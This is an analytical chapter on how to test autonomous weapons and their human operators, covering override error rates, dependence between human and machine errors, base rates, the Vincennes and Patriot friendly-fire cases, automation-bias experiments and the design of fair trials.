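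Suppose that the test footage contained no snow, and that B errs on 30% of vehicles in snow. These errors are crude, so operators catch 70% of them, but they still wrongly override 5% of correct outputs. The team therefore errs in 12.5% of decisions in snow. If a fifth of the season's traffic comes in snow, B alone errs in 10% of all decisions and the team in 9.5%, so allowing overrides now reduces errors. It would be best to allow them only in snow, which would lower the rate to 6.5%, but someone would have to notice that conditions were outside the tested range. That is easy with snow but, as Larwood and colleagues acknowledge, can be difficult in general.

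The errors may also differ in kind. Suppose that most of the traffic is military, that the 10 errors B's operators caught would all have been shots at civilian vehicles, and that their 47.5 wrong overrides all let enemy vehicles escape. Removing the override would then add 47.5 hits on lawful targets and 10 wrongful engagements. Total errors would fall, but anyone who thinks a wrongful engagement is more than 4.75 times as bad as a missed target should keep the override.

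Even without the button, someone would still choose where and when B may fire, so B's 5% would be the error rate of a team whose people had different jobs.

### When two checks share their mistakes

In the formula, the share of errors that the operator misses has to be measured on errors this machine actually makes. Soldiers who review footage without the machine might misjudge 10% of the vehicles, but a tester can assume that they would also miss 10% of the machine's errors only if their mistakes are independent of the machine's.

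If two independent checks each miss 10% of errors, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of errors. But the checks may not be independent, because both may rely on the same camera or intelligence report. The classic method for estimating human error, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), allows for this with five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out the equations, in which k is the probability that the second check fails when considered in isolation.

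| Level of dependence | Chance that the second check fails if the first has failed | With k = 10% | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Under high dependence, the second check lets through 55% of what the first one missed. Adding it reduces the misses from 10% to 5.5%, compared with 1% if the two checks were independent.

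Guo and colleagues use the correlation between a person's and a machine's errors to calculate the probability that both err. This probability is the product of the two error rates, e₁ and e₂, plus the correlation multiplied by the square root of e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂). If both error rates are 10%, it comes to 1% plus 9% times the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, the same figure as for high dependence.

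The same arithmetic shows that frequent agreement between the person and the machine is not necessarily reassuring. Suppose that each misjudges 10% of vehicles. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of vehicles, and about 1.2% of those shared judgements are wrong. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, they agree on 91%, but about 6% of the shared judgements are wrong. In the second case they agree more often because they make more of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a judgement is correct.

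*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) traces dependence between errors to a shared mindset. People who have the wrong picture of a situation tend to fit new facts into it, so their later actions go wrong too. A soldier who mistakes a bus for a bomb is probably more likely to get the next step wrong, but one who understands the situation and merely presses the wrong key is not. Whaley and Kelly also warn that a new crew may not be independent, because both crews can pick up the same mindset from their organisation. Dependence ends when someone receives information good enough to change their mind. At the checkpoint, a second soldier watching the same screen would therefore do less to prevent an error than one who radios headquarters to ask whether a patrol is out.

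### Where human reliability analysis gets its numbers

Human reliability analysis is a family of methods, developed largely for nuclear power stations, for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task. It might seem to offer a way to estimate the operator's half of the formula without a trial.

Analysts using THERP divide a job into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and draw a tree of the ways each can succeed or fail. They give every step a basic error probability, adjust it for dependence on the step before, and multiply the probabilities along the branches. The adjustment can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. In a 1980 draft of the THERP handbook from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, three steps have error probabilities of 1, 3 and 5 in 1,000. If the steps are independent, all three fail 1.5 times in 100 million. With low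 dependence between the first two and high dependence between the last two, all three fail nearly 3 times in 100,000, about 1,800 times as often.

Boring and Blackman describe a simpler method, SPAR-H, which starts with a baseline error rate for thinking or for acting and multiplies it by up to eight factors for the circumstances. The baseline for an action is 1 error in 1,000. With hypothetical multipliers of 3 for poor training and 10 for time pressure, the estimated error rate would be 3%.

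Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann explain in the draft handbook how they chose the dependence figures. They first considered a logarithmic scale but rejected it because it made joint failures look too rare. They also tried dividing the range from independence to complete dependence into four roughly equal parts, but the step from zero to low dependence was too big. They settled on values about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from independence to complete dependence for low, moderate and high dependence, because these gave believable answers. They called the values "interim" and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve the problem. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades.

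The handbook's estimates for inspectors also rest largely on judgement. Swain and Guttmann suppose that an inspector on a daily round has a 10% chance of noticing a given fault on the first day and a smaller chance on each following day, which adds up to only a 20% chance over 30 days. Thirty different inspectors making one round each would have a 96% chance. They also assume that an inspector's eye recovers fully within a week, citing common experience of the working week. If two inspectors go round together without a checklist, they assume that the second doesn't improve the chance of finding a fault. These guesses are sensible, but they concern valves in a power station. If the last one also holds for weapons, putting a second soldier at a gun's screen may not make the gun safer.

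Yang and Park have tried to replace the dependence values with data. They used records of students starting up a simulated reactor, because professional operators rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from 20% to 100% of the distance between independence and complete dependence, and most were far above THERP's value for low dependence. Each estimate is based on only one or two cases in which both actions failed, among 12 to 16 students. Yang and Park also took the basic error rate from SPAR-H instead of measuring it. They call the analysis preliminary, and it mainly shows how little data there is for checking the old values.

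According to Whaley and Kelly, THERP analysts treat dependence as the rule because they look at small steps within a task. A SPAR-H event may include several tasks, and Whaley and Kelly consider dependence between such events the exception. An analyst could describe a soldier's check of the gun's classification as either a small step or a separate event, and that choice might determine whether the check counts as independent.

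The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now has a method that considers detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams separately. These functions are closer to a checkpoint crew's work than turning valves is. The NRC also commissioned Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how the method adjusts error probabilities. Even a well-founded error rate for control rooms would not automatically apply to a checkpoint, where the enemy is trying to make the crew err.

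These methods are still useful for finding out which unknown matters most. Suppose that machine A's operators miss 30% of errors in a separate exercise, and nobody has watched them deal with A's own errors. If the operators' failures are independent of the machine's, the team errs in 7.5% of decisions, as before. The figure rises to 7.85% under low dependence, 8.5% under moderate dependence and 11% under high dependence. People using the old weapon err in 8% of decisions, so the force should prefer A if dependence is low, but not if it is moderate. The level of dependence for a new gun can't be looked up in a handbook, so someone has to test the operators on the machine's actual mistakes.

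### Missed targets and wrongful engagements

Like accuracy, the team error rate gives the same weight to letting a car bomb through and firing on a family. Signal detection theory separates these errors. Suppose the software gives each vehicle a score for how much it looks like a target. Targets score higher on average, but some harmless vehicles score higher than some targets. In the simplest version of the theory, which Guo and colleagues apply to both people and machines, the scores of each group follow a bell curve and the two curves have the same spread. The distance between their peaks, divided by that spread, measures how well the software tells the groups apart. Separately, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a vehicle counts as a target.

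Lowering the threshold catches more targets but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Suppose that software detects 95% of targets and gives a false alarm for 1% of harmless vehicles. On the bell-curve assumption, raising the threshold until only 0.1% of harmless vehicles cause an alarm reduces detection to about 81%, although the software's ability to distinguish targets from harmless vehicles hasn't changed.

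People also have thresholds, which orders can change. Suppose one crew detects 95% of targets with 1% false alarms, and another detects 81% with 0.1%. The second crew has a tenth of the first's false-alarm rate but misses almost four times as many targets, so which crew looks better depends on which error is counted. The two may be equally good at recognising targets and differ only in how ready they are to fire. If the crew with the autonomous gun has fewer wrongful engagements than the crew with the machine gun, the reason may be that its software is set cautiously. The commander could perhaps have got the same result by telling the machine-gun crew to be more careful. A fair comparison therefore needs the detection and false-alarm rates of both crews.

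The two errors also respond differently to overrides. At the checkpoint, the soldier at the screen can stop the autonomous gun but cannot make it fire at a vehicle that it has classified as harmless. Such an operator can prevent wrongful engagements but cannot add any, and can add missed targets but cannot prevent any. The team error formula, in which the operator may reverse either answer, then needs to be split in two:

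wrongful engagement rate = false alarm rate × share of false alarms the operator fails to stop

missed target rate = share of targets the machine misses + (share it detects × share of those detections the operator wrongly stops)

Without an operator, a system with 95% detection and 1% false alarms would miss 5% of targets and engage 1% of harmless vehicles. An operator who stops 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the correct ones would reduce wrongful engagements to 0.1% of harmless vehicles but raise missed targets to 9.75%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and on how many targets and harmless vehicles the system encounters.

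### When targets are rare

Suppose 1,000 vehicles come up the road and 10 are military. The software that detects 95% of targets will, on average, raise a correct alarm for 9.5 of these. It will also raise a false alarm for 1% of the 990 civilian vehicles, or 9.9. About 51% of the 19.4 alarms are therefore false. A gun that fired at every alarm would hit civilian vehicles slightly more often than military ones, even though its software classifies 99% of civilian vehicles correctly.

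The software produces this many false alarms even when it works as intended, because there are 99 civilian vehicles for every military one. A small error rate on civilian vehicles therefore produces as many alarms as a high detection rate on military ones. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same software would raise 475 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be false. If only one vehicle were military, about 91% would be false.

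Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of targets detected. Larwood and colleagues list both as refinements of accuracy. Recall and the false alarm rate can carry over from one road to another, as long as vehicles of each kind look similar on both, but precision cannot, because it depends on how common targets are. If half the vehicles on a test range are military, a manufacturer can truthfully report that 99% of the gun's alarms were correct, yet half of the same gun's alarms can be wrong at a checkpoint where few vehicles are military.

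The rarity of targets is a problem for human crews as well as autonomous weapons. A machine-gun crew that detected 95% of targets and mistook 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones would make as many wrongful engagements as an autonomous weapon with the same rates. But if software has picked out 19 vehicles from 1,000, an operator with enough time can examine those 19 much more closely than anyone could examine all 1,000.

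How much this helps again depends on how closely the operator's mistakes are tied to the software's. Suppose the operator, judging alone, would accept 10% of false alarms and wrongly stop 5% of correct ones. If the operator's mistakes are independent of the software's, about 1 false alarm and 9 correct ones remain, so roughly 10% of the shots are at civilians. If the two are highly dependent in THERP's sense, the operator accepts 55% of the false alarms. About 5.4 false alarms then remain alongside the same 9 correct ones, and 38% of the shots are at civilians. An operator who sees only the picture that misled the software may be close to the second case, while one who can flash a lamp at the driver and watch whether the vehicle brakes is more likely to be close to the first.

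## How operators rely on the machine, and when that fails

The team error formula needs both the share of the machine's errors that operators catch and the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override. Even for the same person, both shares can change with training, workload, time pressure, trust in the machine, and how the crew and the machine divide the work. A figure measured on one crew in quiet conditions may be badly wrong for another crew under attack.

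Two military disasters show that crews can fail in very different ways. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner that the ship's sensors had tracked correctly. In 2003 American missile crews let their system attack friendly aircraft that it had misclassified.

### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets at once by radar and displays them to the crew. The ship's missiles destroyed the airliner about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

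According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the sensor data were accurate. The airliner was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the captain fired. But when it was between 15 and 12 miles away, the crew member who reported on tracks announced that it was descending, and he repeated this as it came closer. Three others in the control room agreed, though the investigators could not tell whether they had concluded this independently. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first announcement, the captain decided to fire.

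The crew had also labelled the airliner an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew from the same airfield. An operator had picked up a military identification signal, which the airliner was not sending. His equipment detected signals at a chosen range, which he had set to the airfield. The range did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the signal may have come from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room questioned the label.

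The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the altitude error to a change in track numbers. The captain asked about the airliner by its track number, 4474, and heard, correctly, that 4474 was descending. But Aegis had by then given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to a U.S. Navy jet. On this account, the crew asked about the wrong aircraft and did not simply misread a display. As with the bombing of the Chinese embassy, a test of the machine alone would have missed the problem.

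The crew had to identify the aircraft themselves, with no classification from Aegis to override. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the official inquiry's report that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) contradicts the inquiry by stating that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. For a system like this, testers need to know how often the crew turns correct data into a correct classification, which the formula for overrides does not cover.

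Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the outcome. The aircraft was heading for the ship, did not answer warnings and was 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, while his ship was turning at high speed with one of its guns out of action. Crowe was not a neutral judge, however. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had at first announced that the airliner was diving. He still recommended improving the displays, and suggested that the Navy consider showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

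The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, saw on his own radar that the contact was climbing and judged it to be an airliner. He did not pass this on because he trusted Aegis too much. He assumed that it gave the Vincennes a better picture than his, but the Vincennes crew had misunderstood what Aegis had measured.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon as defined here. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes the system's history, drawing on more than 35 years of work on air defence as an engineering psychologist, most recently at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

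The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are also friendly aircraft and it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The Army originally advised against using the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which left too little time for a person to control each step. After the war, the Army trusted the mode more than Hawley thinks was warranted. He wrote a paper in 1992 on the risks of such automation, but the system's developers did not take his advice.

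During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then a U.S. Navy F-18. After the first accident, commanders ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. The order was meant to give people a second look at each target.

This precaution failed in the second accident. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at the battalion's control post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries under his command only to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode they were in or forgot what the order would do in that mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding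 the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The second look added a human action before each shot but did not ensure that anyone judged the target. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a similar distinction drawn by the American delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes may control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little judgment over the use of force. Testers therefore cannot work out from the number of approvals how many errors the operators would catch.

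The accidents do not provide a catch rate either. Hawley reports that two of the 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in 2003 (18%) were attacks on friendly aircraft, but he does not say how many false tracks crews caught. The friendly-fire losses in Desert Storm also leave out the mistakes that crews avoided.

Hawley blames the Army for trusting the system naively, preparing crews poorly, and failing to see that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one. A general who asked for his help described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley had warned of such accidents, so he has some stake in this explanation. But the F-18 account supports at least part of it, because an officer who understood the automatic mode would have known what his order would do.

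The two disasters also show why crews need to recognise when the machine is wrong, rather than follow a general instruction to trust it more or to trust it less. More trust in the radar's altitude readings might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, but more trust in Patriot's classifications would have made its crews even less likely to stop a wrong engagement.

### Experiments with aircraft and advice

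Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Researchers cannot tell from accidents how common either tendency is, but they can study this in experiments by giving many people the same decisions and controlling when the advice is wrong.

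In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice when identifying aircraft. Participants had to decide whether pictures showed their own country's planes or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and the picture was partly obscured. They gave a first answer, received advice in most rounds, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn varied at random whether it was correct.

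Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience with it into an index. They estimated that after advice from the AI, people at the bottom of the index switched 20% of the time, people in the middle 25% and people at the top 16%. They interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence. Participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

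In the harder rounds, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice. This fits the idea that pressure makes people rely more on the machine, but the harder rounds always came last, so fatigue or familiarity with the task could have contributed.

Like a count of overrides, these percentages include both right and wrong changes, so they are not rates of automation bias. Switching is also sensible for someone who is guessing, as many participants probably were. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when chance would give 2.5. They were members of the public who had just learned what a tapered wing looks like, so their position differs from that of an experienced air-defence operator who distrusts his own eyes.

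Kahn and colleagues therefore gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. This time they distinguished right advice from wrong, and used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. Across all rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, they estimate rates of 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and views of AI.

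So the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Their training may be the reason, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment cannot establish this because the groups differed in other ways. The cadets came from one country and the public from nine, and the two groups took the survey three years apart. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets got 77% of practice answers correct, compared with 52% for the public. Adjusting for this difference did not remove the gap in how often the groups followed wrong advice.

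Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. The 45% figure is not a rate of wrong overrides.

The study counts people as accepting advice only if they change their answer, but its totals suggest that it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with their first answer. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, 236 cadets would receive AI advice about 524 times, including the times it agreed with them. The total for the cadets is 516. If rounds with agreement were included, the 45% includes many people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

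These results are also hard to apply to weapons because the experimental advice was often wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew whose gun errs once in 100 decisions might therefore miss a larger share of the machine's errors than the cadets did. The experiment also tested only whether people act on wrong advice, not whether they fail to act when a machine gives no warning, as a checkpoint crew might if the gun classified a car bomb as harmless.

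### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

The meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Guo and colleagues cite is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues drew 370 comparisons from these experiments and expressed each as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

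On average, the combination of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). Both results can hold because, when the AI is better than the person, a combination can improve on the person and still fall short of the AI.

The second result is more relevant to a force deciding whether to replace its machine guns, although the people who worked without a machine in these experiments were not crews with lamps and radios. The first result is relevant to deciding whether to let operators override a machine the force has already bought.

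The averages also conceal a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
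|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

When people judged hotel reviews, their changes to the AI's answers included 4 more wrong changes than right ones per 100 decisions. When they judged birds, they made 17 more right changes than wrong ones per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, operators would become less able to correct software as it improves. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and people who are worse than a machine on average may still recognise some of its errors, such as the crude errors in snow in the earlier example.

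Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference on average. A better display therefore may not solve the problem, though displays could still matter in some settings, since results varied widely between experiments and few if any resembled a warship's control room. The type of task mattered more. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27). Deciding whether a vehicle is hostile is a task of this kind.

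### The robots that soldiers drove by hand

Operators can also avoid a machine's autonomous functions altogether. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 U.S. Army trial at Fort Carson, Colorado. Soldiers in modified armoured vehicles controlled armed robotic vehicles during live-fire gunnery and tactical exercises. They had practised in simulators and then in the real vehicles.

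Four robotic-vehicle crews took part in the gunnery. The published scores cover seven engagements per crew, each scored out of 100, with 70 needed to qualify. Crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. The least experienced crew, which was slow to find and destroy its targets, had four of the five failures.

The soldiers had chosen to do many tasks manually, which makes the scores less encouraging than they look. They were slow to adopt the new technology despite substantial training. On a scale from 1 to 7, the operators of the robotic vehicles rated them 1.57 on average for trustworthiness and 1.43 for autonomous capability, while gunners rated them 3.5 and 2. The gunners had not used the autonomous driving themselves, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators' opinions may have influenced them. If so, one crew member's bad experience can make a whole crew use a machine less.

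The soldiers may have been right to do work by hand, because the vehicles were at an early stage of development, had technical faults, and could travel only at limited speed in autonomous mode. Disuse is a mistake only if the crew would have done better with the function on, and the trial did not compare the same task with and without it. Brewer and colleagues also do not say what share of the work the crews did by hand.

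A crew's good score with an autonomous system is therefore not necessarily evidence that the autonomy helped. If the crew at the checkpoint switched the gun to manual whenever a vehicle appeared, its results would mostly reflect the soldiers' own judgement and the performance of a remotely controlled machine gun. Testers could still tell from those results whether the crew did well with the equipment, but to find out why, they would have to record which functions the soldiers used and when.

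### One machine, several divisions of work

The soldiers at Fort Carson changed the division of work themselves, but designers and commanders can also choose it in advance. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated several divisions of work with the same technology. An unmanned ground vehicle has to cross a network of roads that may be mined. A drone films the road ahead, a person or an AI classifies it as clear or not clear, and a person or an AI then chooses which road to take. These steps repeat until the vehicle arrives. The AI is faster, but its performance varies more with the terrain.

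In one arrangement, the person and the AI each classify the types of terrain they are better at. In another, the AI classifies and the person must approve, taking over when the AI's confidence is too low. In a third, the person classifies and the AI overrides when it disagrees and is at least 10% more confident. Singh and Szajnfarber also tested several ways of dividing the choice of route, such as letting the person veto the AI's choice or tell it to be more cautious. They measured how long the vehicle took, how many mines it hit, and how many roads were wrongly classified.

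Singh and Szajnfarber found that combinations of a person and an AI did not always perform somewhere between the person alone and the AI alone. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the person misclassifies 8% of both open and wooded roads, while the AI misclassifies 2% of open roads and 20% of wooded ones, and that there are equally many of each. The person alone errs 8% of the time and the AI alone 11%. If the AI takes the open roads and the person the wooded ones, they err 5% of the time, which is better than either alone. If they swap, they err 14% of the time, which is worse than either alone. The difference comes entirely from how they divide the roads, since their error rates on each type of road are the same in both cases.

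Enlarging the map, with the density of mines and the levels of confidence unchanged, also greatly altered how some arrangements performed relative to others. An arrangement that does well in a trial on a short route might therefore do poorly on a long one. A likely reason is that some of the simulated people change their behaviour as they go. In the arrangement where the person approves the AI's classifications, each correct decision by the AI lowers the confidence that the person requires of it, and hitting a mine raises it by 20%. After a long run of correct classifications, such a person checks fewer of them and would catch fewer errors. The team error formula can still describe the whole journey on average, but a single catch rate would not show that the danger is greatest at the end of such a run.

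No real people took part, however. Singh and Szajnfarber wrote the rules for how the simulated people behave, and these rules differ between arrangements. The person who approves classifications trusts the AI more as it gets them right, while the person who can hand decisions over to the AI becomes more "paranoid" with each consecutive road classified as clear. Both reactions are plausible, but a difference between the two arrangements may come from these assumed reactions rather than from how the work is divided. Singh and Szajnfarber also report that the effects were statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it would be in a trial with soldiers, because a simulation can be repeated until even a small difference is significant.

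*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also uses simulated people, though for a different kind of work. It warns that they may show quirks of the simulator and vary less than real people do, and it recommends using simulations to find ideas worth testing on real people, not to replace those tests. The minefield results suggest one such test. Real crews would use the same machine with two different divisions of work, on both a short route and a long one, and researchers would count how many of the machine's errors the crews catch early and late in the journey.

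## Designing a fair comparison

A trial with real crews can still be unfair. Suppose a force gives the autonomous gun to its best soldiers, after six weeks of lessons from the manufacturer, and compares them with reservists who last fired their machine gun in the spring. The first group will probably make fewer errors, but nobody could say how much of the difference came from the gun. Testers have to settle the task, the people, the baseline, the measures and the size of difference that matters before the trial starts, because if they wait until they have seen the results, they can make choices that favour the weapon they prefer.

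### The same task, for ordinary crews

Both groups need the same orders and the same kind of traffic, weather and light, because these conditions can decide the result, as snow did for machine B. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues address the same problem in *Integrated System Validation* (1997), guidance for the NRC on testing new nuclear control rooms together with their crews. They warn against picking too many scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or certain to end well. They ask for scenarios with broken instruments, tired operators, and a sudden rush of signals after a long quiet spell. A checkpoint test might include a night with one vehicle an hour until three arrive together. Testers can include more fog than the road normally has, so that they see enough decisions in fog, if they then weight the results by how much fog they expect in service.

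Participants should be the kind of people who will do the job. O'Hara and colleagues want licensed operators rather than instructors or engineers. They would exclude members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews known to be especially good.

Training is harder to equalise. The same number of hours will not make two groups equally skilled if one has used machine guns for years and the other got its gun last month. The same guidance recommends training participants until further practice no longer improves their results, but never on the test scenarios. It also recommends training that closely resembles what the real staff will get. These aims conflict if a force plans to give its crews only a fortnight on the new gun, because they may go into combat before their results level off. Testing crews after the fortnight and again after more practice would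 show how well they will perform at first and how well experienced crews can use the gun.

### The baseline

The force's current equipment is the right baseline for predicting what will happen if the force only changes weapons. But the autonomous gun costs money and needs people to maintain it, and the force could use both for something else, such as the week's training that put a poor machine-gun crew ahead in an earlier example. The better baseline for deciding what to buy is therefore the best non-autonomous alternative for the same money and number of people, which might be a machine gun with a thermal camera, a second radio and a longer training course.

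If the autonomous gun comes with cameras and radar and the machine gun does not, the autonomous gun's crew may do better because it sees better, not because software selects the targets. Testers who want to know whether autonomy itself helps should give the machine-gun crew the same camera and radar feeds. They could test three groups, one with the current machine gun, one with the machine gun and the added sensors, and one with the autonomous gun, but each extra group needs about as many trials as the others.

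Someone also has to choose the best alternative, and a manufacturer has a strong incentive to propose a weak one. One safeguard is to let officers who favour the old weapon choose its equipment and train its crews, within the same budget.

Last year's records are a poor substitute for a comparison group. They cost almost nothing to use, but the traffic, the enemy's tactics and how often people report mistakes may all have changed since then.

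### What to count, and what "no worse" means

The main measures should be the rates of wrongful engagements and missed targets. Testers will also want to record delays, road closures and crew losses. But if they compare ten independent measures and the weapons do not really differ, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a difference at the usual 5% significance level (1 − 0.95^10). So before the test begins, they should name the measures that will decide the result. For example, they might require the human-machine team to have a lower rate of wrongful engagements without a higher rate of missed targets.

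Testing whether a new weapon is "no worse" than an old one requires a figure for how much higher its error rate can be. A trial with 20 decisions per group might find 2 errors with the old weapon and 4 with the new one. That difference is not statistically significant, but the trial is too small to show that the weapons performed equally well. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from the new weapon being 12 percentage points better to its being 32 points worse.

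A non-inferiority trial avoids this mistake. Testers fix a margin, the largest disadvantage they will tolerate, and the new weapon passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of it. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a weapon passes if its interval runs from 3 points better to 1 point worse. If the interval instead extends to 3 points worse, the weapon fails, even though its crews made exactly as many errors as the comparison crews.

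Statistics cannot determine the margin. Commanders can weigh a few more missed targets against the soldiers or money that the new gun saves. Setting a margin for wrongful engagements means deciding how many more people the force is willing to attack wrongly in exchange for those savings. Such a margin also fits badly with Wood's legal argument, because he reads Article 57 as favouring the weapon that harms fewer civilians, and a weapon that is at most 2 points worse might still harm more.

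### Different crews or the same ones

In a between-group trial, each crew uses only one of the weapons. Testers should assign the crews at random, because commanders who choose will be tempted to send their best people to the weapon they like. With few crews, random assignment can still produce unequal groups. If testers split six crews at random into two groups of three, the three best crews end up together one time in ten. Testers can reduce this risk by pairing crews with similar records, then choosing at random which crew in each pair uses which weapon.

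In a crossover trial, every crew uses both weapons, one after the other, so differences in skill between crews largely cancel out. However, the order in which crews use the weapons can bias the comparison. Suppose crews err in 20% of decisions in their first week on the range and 15% in their second, whichever weapon they have. If every crew starts with the machine gun, the autonomous gun will look 5 percentage points better than it is. Starting half the crews on each weapon prevents this, because practice then helps both equally.

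Reversing the order does not remove every such effect. Crews that have let software find targets for a week may search less carefully when they go back to binoculars, while crews that start with binoculars have no such handicap when they switch to the autonomous gun. The machine gun would then look worse than it is. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a study that may show this effect in colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared before and after, so something else may have caused the fall. If testers suspect an effect like this, they can use only the data from each crew's first week, which turns the crossover into a between-group trial with half the data.

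The scenarios need a balanced order too, because crews learn from them. O'Hara and colleagues suggest a Latin square. With scenarios A, B and C, one crew gets them in the order ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB, so that each scenario comes first, second and third once. But B still directly follows A in two of the three orders, and something in A might reveal what happens in B. Adding three crews with the reversed orders (CBA, ACB and BAC) makes each scenario directly follow each of the others equally often.

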